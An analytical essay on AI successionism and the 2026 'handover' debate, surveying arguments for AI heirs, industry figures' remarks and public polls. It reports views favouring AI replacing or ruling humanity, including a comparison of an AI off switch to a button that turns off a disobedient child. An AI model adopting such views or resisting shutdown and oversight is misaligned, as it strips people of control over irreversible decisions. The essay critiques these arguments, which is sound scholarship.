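Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, took a middle position. In a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later analysed, he asked which AIs would be worth having as successors even if they didn't want what we want. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth at least 90. Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would meet this demanding standard.

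He treated whether an AI can suffer and whether its goals are worthwhile as separate questions, so a conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler. He thought people who imagine AIs as children making their own strange art among the stars could just as accurately imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some equivalent of profit. He also worried that companies would make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

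Christiano based his case for accepting some unaligned AIs on the golden rule. He imagined growing a civilisation inside a computer, watching how its members treated others, and handing them our world only if they would do the same for strangers in our position. They would be artificial and nobody would have aligned them with us, yet leaving them the universe might be better than risking an empty one. Christiano called this way of building an AI hideously intractable, but used it to show that an unaligned AI need not be worthless. He still preferred an aligned AI because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

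He guessed that good successors might recover a quarter of the value that people would otherwise lose by building unaligned AI, but said that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* later disputed the assumption that such AIs would have random or alien preferences, which it attributed to the popular image of the paperclip maximiser. Its evidence for the image's influence was thin, a Twitter poll, but the objection has force against anyone who treats the paperclip maximiser as a forecast rather than an illustration.

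### The renewed case for AI heirs

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards by trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk for a conference in Shanghai that people should prepare for succession to AI and not fear it. He set out his reasons in four steps when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, interviewed him in 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
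2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. His argument gives no reason to prefer AI successors, since augmented humans satisfy it equally well. Its fourth step also leaves out motive, as in the giant cheesecake example. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would answer that resources help with almost any goal. But that answer is not reassuring, because it implies that machines would tend to take power even if their goals were worthless.

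Sutton gave reasons for viewing succession positively that did not depend on its being inevitable, and he accepted that it could turn out badly. He argued that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that success would be a triumph. It would also move the universe from replication, in which parents make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, to design. He counted this as one of four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. But a later stage isn't always better, since a universe in which every star had burnt out would also be at a later stage.

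Sutton thought it was up to us whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would not settle the matter, because Nazis were human and nobody would gladly hand power to a generation of them. Sutton said the present world is bad enough to make him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. He suggested that we treat AIs as good parents treat children, teaching them sound values without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He agreed that change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because if nobody can coordinate the world, people who object can't be guaranteed a choice.

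Daniel Faggella, a writer and podcaster, has a stricter test. His "worthy successor" is a mind so capable and morally valuable that we would prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future. It must be conscious and keep expanding what he calls potentia, all the powers by which a living thing persists and acts. Hanson proposed a different requirement in *Robin Hanson*, an interview with Faggella. He said that a successor must be adaptive, and that our civilisation is losing the ability to adapt.

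Faggella's argument doesn't rest on inevitability alone, because he gives a standard that a machine could fail. He does rely on inevitability when he dismisses lasting human rule as a fantasy, but even if our rule will end, it doesn't follow that we should end it. A larger problem is that it's unclear what would count as more potentia. If it means complexity, one standard measure, the length of the shortest program that can produce a thing, is highest for random noise. Using the word "potentia" instead avoids that result only while the word is undefined. Faggella's defenders say that he is asking what kind of process should govern the future, without presupposing that AIs will take our place. That question is worth asking, but it doesn't justify handing over power before someone has answered it.

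The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) drew on work by the physicist Jeremy England in their 2022 statement of principles. England had proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of it. The founders saw life, intelligence and economic growth as products of this tendency and urged people to work with it. They also said they had no special loyalty to biological minds.

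Of all these arguments, e/acc's moves most directly from "will happen" to "should happen". A forest fire also dissipates energy, but that is no reason to help it spread. And if the drive towards intelligence is universal, it doesn't need supporters. Accelerationists have a better argument that growth has made people richer and healthier. That is a good reason to want more technology, but because it depends on people's welfare, it doesn't support replacing them.

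Some critics hold that people may defend their families and their species without first proving that humans are the best possible use of matter, just as parents may feed their own child before a cleverer one. An obvious objection is that an AI company, or an AI, could claim the same right to pursue its own ends. But an AI takeover would require a right to take what others have, which is broader than a right to protect what one has.

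### Torres's objection to the label

In October 2026 Torres argued that the term "AI successionism" misleads the public by making a small group look like the only people who want humanity replaced. Many of that group's fiercest opponents also hope for a posthuman future, but they want an aligned superintelligence to help them merge with machines or upload their minds. On this account, alignment researchers and successionists disagree partly about which successors should replace us.

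Torres distinguished a coexistence view, on which posthumans and ordinary humans both survive, from a replacement view, and considered coexistence implausible. Unaltered humans, Torres argued, would be economically and politically useless in a world run by posthumans, and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted. Torres also quoted Yudkowsky wondering aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep.

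The objection is right that opposing AI successors doesn't commit anyone to preserving *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky argues for protecting human values and says little about human bodies. But Torres is too quick to infer what supporters of a posthuman future want from what that future might lead to. Someone who hopes for a longer life and a better memory may be naive about what would happen to people who decline these enhancements, without wanting those people gone. The prediction is also less certain than Torres suggests. Whether powerful posthumans would tolerate people who are of no use to them depends on what the posthumans value, and many humans now pay to protect animals that are of no use to anyone.

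### Four possible heirs

Suppose that in some distant century no unaltered humans remain. Nobody killed them. They gradually stopped having unaltered children, and one of four heirs now has the solar system:

- enhanced humans with edited genes and brain implants, who still fall in love and get bored
- uploads with the same feelings
- conscious AIs that delight in endless patterns no human could find interesting, and care nothing for friendship or freedom
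- an unconscious optimiser that is turning the planets into paperclips

None of these writers has judged exactly these cases, so the table gives the answers that their arguments imply.

| Position | Enhanced humans | Uploads | Conscious AIs with alien values | Unconscious optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Christiano | Probably accept | Probably accept | Depends on what they want | Reject |
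| Hanson | Accept | Accept | Accept | Unclear |
| Sutton | Accept | Accept | Accept | No clear ground to reject |
| Faggella | Only as a stage | Only as a stage | Accept if they keep expanding | Reject |
| e/acc | Accept | Accept | Accept | No clear ground to reject |
| Torres | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Yudkowsky accepts the first two heirs because they have kept our values, but he would withdraw his approval if an upgrade removed their capacity for boredom. He rejects the conscious AIs, even though they are happy, because nothing they do descends from anything we cared about. Hanson would call the conscious AIs our descendants as long as our culture had shaped their ancestors. His view of the optimiser is less clear, because he usually answers that AIs which grow up in human roles won't turn out like that.

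Sutton told Patel that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and a paperclip maker may be superb at that. He could call it one of the bad outcomes he allows for, but his four steps and his stages of the universe give no reason why it would be bad. The problem is greater for the e/acc argument, because a machine that captured the output of every star to make paperclips would do very well by that argument's physical measure.

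Christiano and Faggella's views differ if the unconscious machine's goal is instead to fill the planets with free and happy people. Christiano could then accept the machine as a successor, because he cares more about what a successor wants than about what it experiences. Faggella would still have to reject it because it is not conscious, although the people it created could qualify if they later surpassed it.

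## Who holds these views: interviews, reported remarks and polls, 2015 to 2026

To estimate how many people accept the published arguments for AI heirs, and how many of those people are in a position to act on them, we depend mostly on what individuals have told journalists and on what others remember them saying.

### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk about whether people should let digital minds take over. Musk was against it, and Page accused him of "speciesism", the bias towards one's own species that Bostrom had also rejected. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the exchange to 2015. A 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, dates it to 2017, probably because the physicist Max Tegmark described it that year in his book *Life 3.0*. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography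 of Musk describes the two men arguing over the same question at a birthday party in 2013.

Tegmark reports that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and thought it wrong to restrain digital minds. Tegmark heard the argument himself, so he is a better witness than most. Musk has often retold the story, though he has an interest in appearing as humanity's defender. The accounts agree well enough to accept that Page held this view at the time. They don't show that he would have accepted human extinction, since he could have wanted digital minds to be free and expected them to leave people in peace.

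### Open support after 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) gave the idea of machines succeeding humans a more public following. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, called it a "meta-religion". Vox listed several well-known people who associated themselves with it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. Sam Altman told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me."

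These statements are public rather than secondhand, but they are poor evidence of support for replacing humans. Andreessen's list of patron saints also included Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. Altman was boasting about speed, and he later spoke against letting AI run society. Tan may simply have expected Verdon's company to make money. All three wanted AI developed quickly, but many people want that because they expect it to make humans richer.

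Richard Sutton was much more explicit when the Wall Street Journal's essayist interviewed him after coming across one of his posts on X. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought their extinction "would be OK". He also compared wanting an off switch for AI to a parent wanting a button that turns off a disobedient child. Because Sutton is named and was answering a direct question, his reply is stronger evidence than anything reported of Page. But his approval was conditional, and he did not tell the essayist that humans are in fact holding the universe back.

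The essayist then asked Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, how common such ideas were. Lanier said they came up regularly when AI researchers talked at dinners and parties, where he had heard people complain that having children makes parents too committed to the human species. He thought the believers were few but held very influential positions. Lanier dislikes the view and was describing other people's private talk, so his estimate is only a rough guide. The essayist called the position "niche".

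### Two invited audiences

In 2025 Daniel Faggella, who wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", held two symposia on the subject. The first, in June, drew about a hundred guests to a San Francisco mansion, according to Wired. The second was held in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended it for Vox on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name.

Samuel saw people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella's talk drew loud applause. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist who wanted a kind of posthuman descendant proposed merging humans with AI and then letting the AI direct its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company went further and was content with an AI successor, saying it was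 fine if no humans survived because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. Samuel noted that some guests thought of themselves as transhumanists and did not use the word "successionist".

The quoting rule prevents readers from checking who the researcher was, whether he had any authority at his company or whether he would defend the remark in public. It may also have led him to speak more frankly. His remark shows that at least one person doing this work holds the view in its most extreme form.

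The guest list doesn't show how many of the guests' colleagues agree with successionism. If an organiser invites the hundred keenest people out of ten thousand, the room will look the same whether the other 9,900 are mildly sympathetic or appalled. Attending didn't imply agreement either. One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. If so, the audience was very unlike the rest of the country. Vox nevertheless concluded that successionism is "not a fringe view". The view may well have influence, given where the guests worked, but a few well-placed believers would explain the guest list as well as many would.

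### Musk's two bootloaders

After his quarrel with Page, Musk backed a posthuman alternative to humans being succeeded by machines. He said he had created Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to help humanity merge with AI. He had already warned about machine succession in August 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was looking increasingly probable.

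On 5 October 2026, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in reply to a post that recalled what he had called superintelligence in 2014. Torres reported that many people shared Marcus's view that Musk was ready to replace humans. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, came closer to Teslo's milder reading and classed Musk as "resigned", drawing on a survey of public statements by founders of AI companies. In that survey, Musk went from fearing in 2015 that humans would become an AI's pet Labrador to accepting it in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report, describes the Labrador comparison as a forecast Musk has repeated for more than a decade, which would mean that his attitude has changed more than his prediction.

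Musk may also have meant only that if humans turn out to be a bootloader, it would be better for their work to reach the stars than to come to nothing. The image leaves unclear whether humans survive, because a real bootloader normally stays on the disk after the main system starts. He has also continued to back technology that would let human brains keep up with machines. Still, the two posts are unusually direct evidence of a change, because he used the same image twelve years apart, first for an outcome he hoped to avoid and then for a kind of success.

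### Explanations and replies

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionism spreads because it relieves AI developers' unease. Developers who want to be good people but think their work might end in disaster can resolve that conflict, without changing jobs, by seeing AI as humanity's noble next step. Nobody has to invent this view on purpose, because people try out many ideas and pass on the ones that make them feel better. Kulveit added that chatbots may spread softer versions of it, because the chatbot characters people become attached to often talk about partnership between humans and AI or claim to be conscious.

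Some readers objected that the thrill of knowing a terrible secret could explain the fear of AI in the same way. Others thought many successionists had reached their view by reasoning from beliefs about consciousness and value. Kulveit replied that he did not explain all ideas by the comfort they bring. He thought successionism needed such an explanation because it does not help anyone predict events or cooperate, and almost no philosophers endorse it.

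The hypothesis would be more convincing with evidence that developers become successionists after they start to worry about their work, or that they hold the view more often than equally well-informed outsiders. It also fits some of the main figures poorly. Moravec welcomed machine successors in 1988, when few of his colleagues thought their work was dangerous, and Hanson and Faggella do not build AI for a living. Even if the hypothesis is right about developers, it doesn't show that their conclusion is false, because a belief people are glad to hold can still be true.

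In Vox, Samuel responded to successionism by calling for a new humanism. Samuel argued that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which humans count for less than a cleverer species. But Samuel also criticized the humanism of Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which supports using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. Samuel pointed out that humans have always changed, and that even farming altered the shape of our jaws. The Pope's position is close to that of the bioconservatives of the early 2000s. Samuel's position rejects AI successors but leaves room for some posthuman descendants, although it still needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

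### The handover dispute

In the autumn of 2026 the argument moved from replacing humans with AI to handover, in which humans would survive but AI would take charge. In October the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover", which separated the two ideas. As Parekh summarised it, successionists want AI to rule even if it tramples on human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think aligned AIs might serve those interests best if they were in charge. Alexander described five versions of handover, including "President Claude" and "Night Watchman". In the most extreme, "God", once people are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned, they ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

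Teslo brought the subject to a wider audience on 11 November, after living in San Francisco for three weeks. She reported that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes, often because they expected the alternative to be extinction. Her main objections were that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and that most of humanity would never have consented to its rule. Alexander's condition that people must first be satisfied also raises the problem of consent, because he would need to say which people. A week later, Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the effective altruism movement had become too open to handing the future to AI and that humanists should take the lead.

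On 25 November Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a 2023 slide, made public through litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval.

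The report's other evidence was public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists, and that in one possible economy AIs would distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

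Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said the Axios report confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but Axios stood by its story.

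The denial and the report conflict less than they seem to. The headline referred to surrendering free will, but the opening sentence mentioned only "some decision-making power", which people already give up when they let an AI write their code. Amodei was describing his own view, and he could be sincere even if some of his employees held a different one. Parekh noted that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". On 5 December, Williams cited statements by other Anthropic leaders as reasons not to believe the denial.

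Whether people could reverse a decision is a better test than how important it is. A city that lets AI drive its buses can hire drivers again, but people who have asked an AI to arrange the whole world as it sees fit probably can't undo that choice. Letting an AI distribute a country's income falls in between, because people could vote to replace it at first but might lose that power once they depended on it.

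Rival executives publicly opposed handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that supporting handover, or at least expecting it, was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, and he called this the "silent consensus". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejected that description. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using phrases about human control for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products as everyone else. He had a point, since a company can oppose handover and still develop the systems that would make it possible, but Anthropic had as much to gain from denying support for handover.

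Mowshowitz argued on 4 December that the critics had no workable alternative. He thought that every other plan he knew of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, would either lead to something worse or soon fail. One example was Boaz Barak's plan to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thought that people would quickly lose control on the present course. His plan needed a cap on the speed of progress, and he did not know a good way to set one.

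This is a serious challenge to Altman and Wang, who oppose handover while competing to build the systems in question, but less so to critics who would accept a pause. The argument has been public for only a few months, so the failure to find a third plan doesn't prove that there isn't one. Handover is also unfinished as a plan, because nobody has explained how people would confirm that an AI deserved permanent power before handing it over.

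Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, described having the same feeling when reading Musk's post, Alexander's essay and Amodei's account of the future, and when watching someone present slides that Claude had written. Many readers probably shared it, but the four things are different, and the slides involve neither replacement nor handover.

### Estimates and polls

The most often quoted figure for support among specialists is Teslo's 30 to 40 per cent. Parekh reported that this was Teslo's estimate of the share of people in the AI safety community outside the AI companies who hold some version of the handover view, and that she thought the share was higher among people in core roles at the companies. Teslo based her estimate on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, and she counted people who were only resigned to handover as a way to avoid something worse. Williams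 repeated the figure as the share of the whole AI safety community that "supports" handover, without mentioning that it covered only people outside the companies or that some of them were merely resigned.

Even in its original form, the estimate is only an informed guess, because Teslo met people through her own contacts and did not ask them all the same question. A random sample of fifty people, with 35 per cent favouring handover, would still have had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, too wide to justify a range of 30 to 40 per cent. The estimate also does not measure support for replacement, which Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety rejects.

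The public's view of handover is better documented. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent took a negative view of an AI-run future and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The other 41 per cent were not all supporters, since some will have been unsure. Fear of extinction alone can't explain these answers, because respondents were asked about futures that were supposed to have gone well.

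The same poll found that 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI, which matters to those who hope the public will come to see AIs as children. It also found that 58 per cent would press a button to stop AI from advancing, but people might press it because they feared for their jobs rather than because they objected to AI replacing humans. None of these figures measures opinion on replacement.

The polls closest to the question of posthuman descendants are about human enhancement. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 69 per cent of American adults were worried about brain implants that would improve the minds of healthy people. Forty-eight per cent would want gene editing to reduce their own baby's risk of disease, and 50 per cent would not. Both questions were about modest changes, not about whether people should become something more than human.

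Blue Rose's results describe opinion at one moment, so they can't show whether the public has turned against machine successors since the 1990s. That would require answers to a similar question from a similar sample in that decade. The 1992 workshop that Vinge described can't serve as the baseline because its participants were estimating dates rather than judging whether computers should take over.
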